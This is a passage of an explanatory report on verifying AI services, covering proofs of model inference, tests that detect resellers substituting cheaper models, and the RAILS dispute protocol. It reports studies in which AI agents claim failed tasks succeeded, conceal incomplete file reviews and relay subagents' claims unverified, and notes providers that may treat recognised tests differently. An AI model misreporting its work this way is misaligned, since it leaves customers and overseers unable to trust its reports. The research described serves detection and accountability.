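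NanoZK's measurements cover only small sizes. Proving one full layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor at a width of 128 (the number of values a layer uses for each token). For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and a width of 768, Wang projects a proving time of 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers. Checking the proof would take around six minutes on a single processor thread. Someone who had the weights could rerun the whole model in seconds, so at this scale the proof saves the checker no work, though it does keep the weights private.

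Full security requires checking every layer. A checker can save time by verifying only some layers, but it then has no evidence about the others. Wang warns that the prover must commit to all the values before learning which layers the checker will choose.

Other systems are much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete answers instead of single tokens, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The start-up Attestable announced results for a far larger model in August, and Anthropic open-sourced a prototype called FlashProve in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives a dishonest router as one reason to want such proofs. The table starts with a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, which Karvonen and colleagues cite as an example of impractical overhead.

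| System | Model | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes per token |
| DeepProve, May 2026 | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve, May 2026 | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second on one GPU |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second on one GPU |

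The hardware differs, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but proofs for large models have clearly gone from impossible in practice to possible but expensive. The speed in the last row comes from *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Few customers would pay that for every reply. If a provider proved one reply in a thousand, chosen at random as in IMMACULATE, its computing costs would rise by only about 7% to 10%.

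Attestable's figures deserve more caution than those of FlashProve, whose code is public and can be tested by others. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could run, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the launch by the Italian IT company noze. Attestable also limited its texts to 16,000 tokens and rounded part of the calculation to 8-bit integers.

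All these proofs refer to a committed model, and the customer has to know which model that is. With published weights, anyone can compute the commitment and compare it with the provider's. With secret weights, a valid proof shows only that the provider used the same model as in its other proven replies. The provider could have committed to a cheap model from the start, although an auditor might detect this by grading its answers to a set of test questions and demanding a proof for each answer.

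### Proofs of a whole agent run

The bookkeeping agent calls its model many times and uses tools in between, so a proof of one reply covers only a small part of the job. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the full transcript, including what the tools returned. The proof includes a web proof of the response for a tool on the web, and a proof of the tool's program for a tool that the provider runs itself.

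zkAgent saves time by proving everything at the end. Each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it, so the prover can run the finished transcript through the model once and prove that single pass, instead of making a new proof for every token. With GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, this took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in all, and checking took 0.42 seconds. An earlier system, zkGPT, was 767 times slower at proving and needed over an hour for the check. For a real run of a coding assistant, zkAgent produced the proof in about 100 seconds, and a checker verified it in 0.28 seconds.

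*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a less demanding approach that doesn't prove the model's calculation at all. It treats the model as an outside service and uses a web proof for each of its replies. The agent's own code runs in a zkVM, a system that executes an ordinary program and proves that it did so correctly. After each turn *t*, the agent's state becomes

*S*ₜ = (*S*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

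where *q* is the question or tool response that came in, *a* the model's answer and *o* the output of the tool it called. Each turn's proof also confirms the proof of the turn before, so the last one covers the entire run. The customer has to trust the model's provider to run the advertised model, as with other web proofs. In exchange, the method works with commercial models whose owners make no proofs.

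For the invoice job, either kind of proof would establish how many register lookups the agent made. It would also show that the count of three followed from the agent's program and the model's answers.

### Correct computations with false answers

Basu's objection to zero-knowledge proofs, that a correctly run model can still give a false answer, applies equally to re-execution. Suppose an invoice has a blurred total of €1,850 and the bookkeeping agent's model reads it as €1,350. Token-DiFR will find no suspicious differences, and an IMMACULATE audit will pass the provider. Repeating the job with the same model will probably produce the same misreading, and five independent checkers who use that model may all agree on it.

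The same problem arises with the inputs. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduces a Cambridge-led project that will study how a supplier's agent could prove its claims to a buyer's agent. It anticipates the objection that cryptography can only prove how one number relates to another. A proof can show that the count of three came from a particular file of invoices and a particular copy of the register, but someone has to compare the file with the paper invoice to find out that the total was €1,850.

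## Testing from outside which model a provider runs

Attestations, proofs and checks such as Token-DiFR need the provider's cooperation, which many providers don't offer. The bookkeeping firm might buy model access from a reseller that advertises an expensive model at a discount and returns only text. The firm can still send the reseller questions and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

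The purchasing company would struggle to test the bookkeeping agent this way, because the agent's private instructions and tools affect its answers and the company has no trusted copy of the whole agent for comparison.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models are bad at being random, which makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose the bookkeeping firm asks the model developer's own service to flip a coin 100 times and gets 80 heads. The reseller's service gives 60 heads. The firm wants to know whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability of each answer. A standard measure of the difference is

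χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

The expected counts assume that the two services behave identically. Since 140 of the 200 answers were heads, each service should have given about 70 heads and 30 tails. Comparing the actual counts with these gives a χ² of about 9.5. Two services running the same model in the same way would differ this much in well under 1% of tests.

With only ten flips each, eight heads against six would be the same percentage difference, but luck alone would produce a gap of at least two nearly half the time. More samples help because random variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, while a real difference stays the same size. Four times as many answers halve the random variation.

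The test can flag a service that runs the advertised model (a false alarm) or pass one that runs something else (a missed detection). Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but causes more missed detections. To reduce both, the tester needs to collect more answers or ask better questions.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this kind of comparison to commercial model services. Its test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes to a model, such as quantization, with about ten samples per prompt. Of the 31 Llama services tested in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that didn't fit the original weights.

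Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use χ² much as in the coin example. They ask five simple questions, such as picking a number or a color, 50 times each, and combine the five results. Building the reference takes 5,000 answers, but the tester can reuse it. They tested every substitution among 16 recent models. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each test cost $0.003 to $0.048. Those decisions covered 15 substitutions for every honest case, so the percentage gives little information about false alarms, which the test is designed to keep to about 5%.

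### Single-token fingerprints

In July, Bruckner (2026) showed in *One Token Is Enough* that such a test can work with one-word answers. He sent ten requests, such as naming a random animal or a favorite number, to 165 models through OpenRouter. He asked in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44 in total.

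A model's fingerprint is the distribution of its answers to each request. The method measures the distance between two fingerprints on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common) and accepts a service whose distance from the reference is below a threshold. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed detections were equally common, both rates were 7.3% using all 40 combinations of request and language, and 10.6% using eight combinations, or about 120 queries.

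These rates come from comparing two halves of the answers for the same model, from the same mix of providers. A customer would usually compare two different providers, which is harder, and when Bruckner did this, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers of the same model were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He doesn't treat these cases as fraud, because updated weights or openly permitted quantization could explain them. Even GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, compared with a median of 0.463 for different models.

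The study also left out models that always reason before they answer, because their first visible word isn't a direct response. The error rates therefore don't apply to those models.

### Services that mix models

A reseller could send only some requests to a cheaper model, which would be harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a test called IRIS to detect this as well as full substitution. For mixed services, it works roughly like this:

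1. The tester asks a trusted copy of the advertised model, and a set of likely substitutes, for short random strings such as sequences of digits.
2. A classifier learns to tell the models apart from 179 features of the strings, such as how often each symbol appears.
3. The tester sets a cutoff for strings that look untypical of the advertised model. IRIS calls such an answer a "tell".
4. The tester calculates how many requests the test needs and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.
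5. The tester sends the requests and counts the tells.

Let *a* be the share of tells among the advertised model's answers, *q* the share among the substitute's, and ε the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. The expected share of tells is

*p* = (1 − ε)*a* + ε*q*.

If *a* is 5%, *q* is 65% and the reseller diverts 30% of requests, then *p* is 23%. The tester should see about 18 tells in 80 answers instead of four. The tester can also solve the equation for ε to estimate how much traffic the reseller diverts.

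In tests on 17 models, IRIS detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time with 80 queries, and had an average false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of advertised model and substitute. The other 54 failed a preliminary check, often because the models were close relatives or the advertised model's strings weren't distinctive. One pair had a false alarm rate of 56%, though a stricter version of IRIS reduced the worst rate to 39%. Zhang, Zhang and Qin built the mixtures themselves from real answers, so the tests don't measure how often commercial gateways mix models.

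When a service replaces the model on every request, the test's error falls roughly exponentially with the number of queries. Detecting a service that diverts only a small share of requests to another model takes many more queries. With 80 queries, IRIS detected a 10% diversion only 30% of the time. For this version of the test, halving the diverted share roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

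### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, hardware and numerical precision, and some add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user may not see). Miao and colleagues changed such settings while keeping the model the same. One DeepSeek model failed at least 99% of tests after changes such as a request for answers in a structured format. A failure on their test therefore can't show whether the model or a setting changed. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model, and attributes this to quantization and differences in low-level software.

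Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a reputable provider could fail Gao and colleagues' test because it used different serving software. The test also usually missed quantized versions of smaller models.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a method in October that allows for many of these differences. As with Token-DiFR, the tester runs its own copy of the model over each answer, so the method works only for open models, but the provider doesn't have to share a seed. The tester measures how surprising the text is to the model. The score is

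*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A different temperature shifts all the answers' scores together, so API-TAIL adjusts the temperature in its own calculation until the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, since a substitute model tends to produce a few answers that remain very surprising. To set the limit on this count, the tester simulates honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations and takes the highest limit that any of them requires. For long answers from one Qwen model, the test allowed five of 200 answers to score above 3.

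Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services that ran one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They also mixed in answers from six substitute models. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Each test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

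The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same Qwen model. With short answers, the test detected one deployment of that release 33% of the time using 200 requests and 62% of the time using 400. It almost never detected another deployment when the answers were long.

The calibration also has to include the settings that providers use. When the researchers left penalties for repeating words out of the calibration, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. They excluded ten services with unusual setups from the main false alarm figures. One of these openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with long ones.

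### A field study of resellers

Resellers do a lot of business where developers don't sell directly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network that illegally sells access to American models in China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested some unofficial resellers between September and December 2025.

The researchers started from papers at two 2024 research conferences and found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of which used an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the resellers' web addresses, and repeated the search until no new resellers appeared. They found 17 resellers, which 187 papers had used. They chose three to test because these were popular and open to the public, and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

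To judge identity, they used LLMmap, a tool that sends prepared questions and finds the nearest match in a database of known models. A service failed if the nearest match wasn't the advertised model. If it was, but the answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the database entry as the official service's answers, the table lists a weak match:

| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
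|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Weak match | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Weak match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Weak match | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

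Eleven of the 24 services, or 46%, failed, and another three had weak matches. On test services whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and had a false alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one failure, so false alarms can't explain all eleven. The 46% figure describes three popular resellers, though, not the whole market.

The failures also differ in seriousness. Only four of the eleven matched a model from another developer. Two matched a larger model than the customer had ordered (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), and a provider trying to save money would be unlikely to make either substitution.

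The nearest match may not be the model that answered. The two GPT-5 services that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small would probably have scored far lower, so the resellers may have used a stronger model that wasn't in the database.

A service can match the advertised model and still perform worse than the official one. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

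*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range among ten commercial gateways. The paper's classifier recognized 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered the model, the share recognized as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%, with five at 89% or above. One gateway's share of 48% could mean that the gateway mixed models, but different settings could also have lowered the share.

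### What a failed test shows about one answer

All these tests need a trusted reference, and there may not be one. If a company sells a private model it trained itself, customers have no independent copy. A developer may also have retired the version a reseller still advertises, and any reference goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

The results cover only the traffic the tester sampled. A reseller might switch to a cheaper model at busy times, when nobody is testing. A provider that recognises a test may also treat it differently from ordinary requests.

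A failed test is stronger evidence of substitution when substitution is more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 resellers substitute models, and the bookkeeping firm uses a test with Bruckner's error rates of 7.3%. The test would flag about 46 of the 50 dishonest resellers, but also about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so only 40% of the flagged resellers would be dishonest. Repeating the test would remove many chance errors, though an honest reseller with unusual settings would probably fail again.

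A clear failure, repeated and checked against honest configurations, is good evidence that a service didn't behave like the advertised model during the test. It is much weaker evidence about one earlier answer. Suppose the reseller fails on Friday, and the bookkeeping firm wants to know whether a cheaper model misread the blurred total of €1,850 on Tuesday. The reseller may have changed models in between. Even if it sent a random 30% of requests to the cheaper model all week, the chance that this model handled that invoice is only 30%, and the advertised model might have misread it too.

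Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend running a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw answers with details such as response times. The firm would then know whether the reseller had also failed on Monday and Wednesday. Failures on those days would make a substitution on Tuesday more likely, but the firm would have needed an attestation or a proof for that particular answer to establish which model read the invoice.

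## Checking that the task was done, and settling disputes

The purchasing company could have proof that the advertised model read all 200 invoices and still not know whether the supplier received its payment notice. The bookkeeping agent may have passed the notice to an e-mail company and got the response "accepted", which usually means only that the e-mail company has queued the message. The supplier's mail server can still refuse the message or put it in a spam folder after the agent has reported the job as done.

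Payment messages can mislead in the same way. In the x402 payment protocol, the server reports the outcome in a message with a "success" field and a transaction number. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* includes a message from a test server whose success field is "true" even though no money moved. The server only simulated the payment and filled in a placeholder for the transaction number. The payer has to look up the transaction on the blockchain to find out whether a real payment went through.

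### How often agents wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents told customers with what the database contained afterwards. It covered 9,876 runs, using eight models from 2025 and 2026, on tau2-bench, a public test in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), they told the customer that the job was done. They admitted the failure in another 44%, and the rest were unclear.

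The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. By setting, it was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but only 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis because there was only one such setting, with 15 false successes.

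Someone who receives a "done" needs a different figure, the share of such messages that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended in a claim of success, that share was

616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%.

Other studies looked at different kinds of work. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gave six browser agents tasks on websites with deliberate faults. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents using twelve models to review sets of files, and recorded which files each agent opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records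 of those sessions.

| Study | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advani | Customer service | 36% of failed runs ended in a claim of success |
| *RUIBench* | Robot tasks | 82% (Claude Code) and 71% (Codex) of failed runs did |
| Yin and colleagues | Faulty websites | 54% to 85% of runs that the agent declared finished had failed |
| Smyth and colleagues | File reviews | 80% of reports on incomplete reviews hid the gap or denied it |
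| Yang and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 37% of all reports had a false or unsupported claim |

The percentages have different bases, so they can't be ranked. The last two rows also compare reports with the agent's own records, not with the final state of the system.

The file reviews are the most similar to the invoice job. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line of it. Just over half of the reports from those incomplete runs explicitly claimed full coverage. The runs with these false claims missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behavior, so the rates for ordinary jobs are probably lower.

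Asking the bookkeeping agent to check its own work would help only partly. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), command-line agents checked their own solutions more than 99% of the time. The checks missed many errors, and when they did expose one, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time on average.

A second language model that reads the conversation isn't a reliable check either. Advani tried five models as judges, and the best pairing of model and instructions reached an AUC of 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better. If staff could review only 10% of the runs, the classifier's picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.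 The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

The evidence the checker sees seems to matter more. A new judge that looked only at the robots' final camera images in *RUIBench*, which the agents had also received, recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the full record of the agent's steps, with an average F1 score of 93%. The purchasing company has no such record of the bookkeeping agent's work, so it has to check the result.

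### Comparing the final state with the requested one

Such a comparison needs a description of the right final state. Yin and colleagues define it in two parts: the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice e-mails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and a sixth message. For the payment notice, the first part would be one message with the right amount in the supplier's mailbox. The second might be that no other supplier received a message and the register did not change.

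The second part is harder to write because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds an unrequested item to a shopping cart. The paper proposes a separate review of everything the agent did, which again requires a record of the steps.

To check the first part, the purchasing company can read the changed record itself. Yin and colleagues tested agents on websites that returned a success message without saving the change. The agents failed 70% of 504 such runs, in which they should have reloaded the record before finishing. The false messages don't explain all of these failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on normal websites. On tasks that required checking the result, people passed 85% of a smaller set, while the agents passed between 20% and 41% of the full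 set.

The second reading should come through a channel that the remote party doesn't control. If the bookkeeping firm were also supposed to update the purchasing company's accounts, the company could check by logging in to its own accounting system. Asking the firm's server whether it had made the update would only produce another statement from the firm. The supplier can confirm that the notice arrived, but it might have reasons to deny this, such as a dispute over a late payment, so its mail server's log would also be useful.

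The timing of the check also matters. In a test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the fault was gone after making a test entry that happened to succeed in the second before the fault came back. A notice can also appear delivered and then bounce an hour later, so checking again the next day may be worthwhile.

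Checking each step separately isn't enough. The robot agents could carry out single movements correctly and still fail the task, and automatically retrying failed movements didn't raise the success rate. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports a similar result for software. Coding agents modified other agents, and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, that agent's account of its own work contradicted the logs, the saved state or the output. As the paper puts it, "A completed entry in the effect log does not show that the workspace converged", where "converged" means reached the requested state.

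### When the reply never arrives

A caller may also get no answer at all. After a broken connection, the purchasing agent can't tell whether the notice went out or whether a second request would produce a duplicate. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, writes this as

O(*s*commit) = O(*s*no-commit),

where O is what the agent can observe and *s* is the true state of the server. A better model can't solve this by reasoning, because the information isn't there.

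The server can let the agent look up whether the change took effect, or it can make repeated requests harmless, for instance by recognizing and ignoring the second one. Wang tested both approaches with three families of models and simulated failures. Looking up the result reduced wrong final claims by 28 percentage points, though the benefit differed a lot between models. Tools that handled repeated or outdated requests safely reduced duplicate effects by 57 points. The July revision of MCP leaves each service to decide whether a repeated request is safe and what evidence shows that the requested change took place.

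### NabaOS's checks without a record of the steps

NabaOS, which relies mainly on receipts from the caller's own software, has a separate procedure for agents whose tool calls it can't record. Basu lists five checks, which would look like this for the invoice job:

1. **Format.** The number of mismatches has to be a whole number, and it can't exceed 200.
2. **Sources.** The software fetches every web page that the agent cites, such as a register entry, and compares it with what the agent reported.
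3. **Calculations.** It repeats any calculation that should give the same result each time.
4. **Dates.** A register entry from next month would be suspicious.
5. **Other sources.** For important claims, it asks an independent source, such as a second company register.

The procedure takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, mostly for network requests. NabaOS reached its 78.4% detection rate for invented sources in Basu's synthetic test by fetching the cited pages. Basu doesn't give separate detection rates for the other four checks when they are used this way.

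According to Basu, NabaOS missed the rest because some websites limit automated requests or block visitors from certain countries, and because pages change. In these cases the software can't tell an invented source from a real one that it failed to load. It probably also missed some because the test counted a source as invented if the agent had never opened it, even if the page exists. If the bookkeeping agent guesses that a supplier's entry is unchanged and cites the correct address, the page will load and may well support the guess.

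### An obligation and its evidence in RAILS

Suppose the supplier never received the notice, and the purchasing company wants its money back from the bookkeeping firm. The two firms need a way to decide what the bookkeeping firm promised and whether the evidence shows that it failed. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposed a protocol for this in June. Both authors work at Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company that is developing the protocol.

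The procedure starts before the work does:

1. Both firms sign an "obligation". It describes the task, what the agent must not do, how to recognize success and which evidence the agent has to submit. It also sets a minimum grade of evidence, a deadline, and rules for payment and appeals.
2. The agent does the job and submits its evidence. Outside parties can add their own. Each item gets a grade based on its origin.
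3. A panel of verifiers examines the evidence. The panel can include programs that test fixed rules, language models and people. Each verifier gives a verdict and lists the items it relied on.
4. The protocol's software discards any verdict that relied on an item below the minimum grade. It weights the others by each verifier's track record and takes the majority.
5. The software issues a payment instruction, which stays provisional until the time for appeals has passed.

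There are six grades of evidence:

| Grade | Origin | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's unsigned word | "done, 3 mismatches" |
| SIGN | The agent's signed statement | The bookkeeping firm's signed receipt |
| WIT | A third-party witness | The supplier's signed statement that the notice arrived |
| REC | A disinterested outside system | The public register's signed receipt for a lookup |
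| ATT | A TEE or similar protected system | An attested log of 200 lookups |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof | A proof that the count follows from the invoices and the register |

The grades rise from top to bottom, except that WIT and REC have no order between them. If *W* is a verifier's reliability, its vote counts as

weight = *W* if every item it relied on meets the minimum, and 0 otherwise.

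This rule stops a panel from mixing weak evidence with strong and presenting it all as strong. If the minimum were ATT, a language model that relied on both the attested log and the agent's unsigned statements would lose its vote.

Knowing where evidence came from isn't enough to settle a dispute. As de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan put it, "Admissibility is a property of provenance, not of sufficiency." In their example, a shopping agent has permission to spend up to $60 on a 100-watt laptop charger, but it buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop. The permission, the payment and the shipping receipt are all genuine and admissible, but none of them shows that the charger fits the order. Comparing an outside record of the product's wattage with the signed obligation decides the case.

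The same distinction matters for the payment notice. An attested log showing that the bookkeeping agent passed the notice to an e-mail company has a higher grade than the supplier's statement that nothing arrived, but the supplier's statement bears more directly on whether the notice arrived. The firms would have to define success in the obligation as arrival in the supplier's mailbox, and set the minimum grade low enough to admit the supplier's evidence.

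If the panel can't reach a verdict with enough confidence, a human arbiter joins it as another verifier. An appeal sends the case back to the panel with any new evidence. A case that still has no clear answer closes as "unverifiable". De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave open who would admit verifiers to the system and who could challenge a decision after the appeal period.

### Tests of RAILS

RAILS has a working reference version, but its published tests used only synthetic cases. In the main test, nine language models decided whether to accept 180 invented reports of finished work. The models on their own accepted between 0% and 97% of the defective jobs that were backed only by the agent's claim. The four models that accepted none of these jobs also approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work.

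With the RAILS rules, none of the nine accepted any of these defective jobs. This follows directly from the minimum grade, which excludes an agent's unsupported word whether it is true or false. The rules also prevent honest firms without better evidence from getting paid. In a simulated market, no jobs went through with a fixed minimum of ATT, but 41% did when the minimum depended on the value of the job.

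About 1.23 million simulated events under attack produced no payment below the minimum. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe this as a check that the software follows its specification, not as a discovery. The guarantee also requires verifiers to report honestly which evidence they used. A single lie may go unnoticed, and the protocol would rely on later audits to find a pattern of lying.

Strict grading can exclude useful evidence. In another group of cases, the only sign of a defect was an informal, unsigned note. RAILS refused to decide because the note fell below the minimum standard for evidence, while Claude Opus 4.8, judging alone, flagged all but one of the defects. An arbitrator in the invoice dispute might also learn a lot from an employee's unsigned message saying that the mail system was down on Tuesday.

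### What payment protocols record

In such a dispute, a payment record mostly shows permission and the movement of money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records permission in a mandate, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe as a signed statement from the user that sets a maximum amount, the permitted sellers and a period of validity. The mandate doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing.

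An x402 payment goes through three messages, which Agentic AI Foundation traces field by field for version 2:

- **The server's offer** gives the service, the price, the currency, the recipient's account and a time limit.
- **The payer's authorization** repeats the chosen terms and adds a signature, both accounts, the amount, the period of validity and a nonce.
- **The server's response** gives success or failure, the payer, the amount and a transaction number.

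None of these fields shows whether the service was any good. If the purchasing company paid $40 for the invoice check, the records could show that its agent agreed to the price and, together with the blockchain, that the money arrived. They would be the same even if the count of three mismatches was wrong. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent goes a little further by linking the user's permission to a completed checkout, but that doesn't show that the purchase was what the user wanted.

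Card payments have a dispute procedure for sellers who don't deliver or who charge the wrong amount. In the charger example, the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, so the buyer would probably have no claim against it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say that failures of this kind have no historical rate, and that payments between two agents have no comparable dispute procedure.

### A chain of three companies

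The purchasing company hired the bookkeeping firm, and the bookkeeping firm uses an e-mail company to send the notice. When the supplier complains that nothing arrived, the evidence is spread across all three:

- The purchasing company has its request and the bookkeeping firm's signed receipt, which says that the job succeeded.
- The bookkeeping firm has a record that it handed over the notice and got the answer "accepted".
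- The e-mail company may have a log showing whether the supplier's mail server took the message or refused it.

The first two records can be valid without showing what happened to the notice. If the e-mail company has deleted its log, the last recorded status is "accepted". The purchasing company can still confirm with the supplier that the notice is missing, but it can't tell whether the e-mail company lost it or the supplier's server rejected it.

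The log may also exist but be confidential, because it contains data about other customers or a contract forbids sharing it. The bookkeeping firm might then read the log and report that the e-mail company delivered the notice. RAILS grades an item by the weakest link it passed through, so this summary would get the grade of the firm's own word even if the original log were signed. An outsider allowed to inspect the log could sign a statement about it, which would count as witness evidence.

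AI agents make such summaries less reliable. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to pass parts of a file review to other agents. The agents covered more files, but when a review was incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The bookkeeping agent could likewise change "accepted" to "sent" and report it as fact.

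RAILS requires a new signed obligation at every handover in a chain. One would bind the bookkeeping firm to the purchasing company, and another would bind the e-mail company to the bookkeeping firm. The hashes of the two documents would show who had promised what to whom. If a company submits no evidence by its deadline, RAILS treats this as a failure to perform. The e-mail company would then be responsible to the bookkeeping firm for the missing log, if its obligation required one. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan still list assigning fault along a chain as an open problem.

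Without such a protocol, the firms need ordinary contracts that do the same. The purchasing company could require the bookkeeping firm to obtain a delivery record and hand it over, or to bear the loss if it can't. The bookkeeping firm would want a matching clause with the e-mail company, since otherwise it could owe a refund that it can't recover from that company. Whether a confidentiality clause or a privacy rule excuses a company from producing its log depends on the contract and the country. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan likewise leave it to the courts to decide how much legal weight a RAILS decision has.
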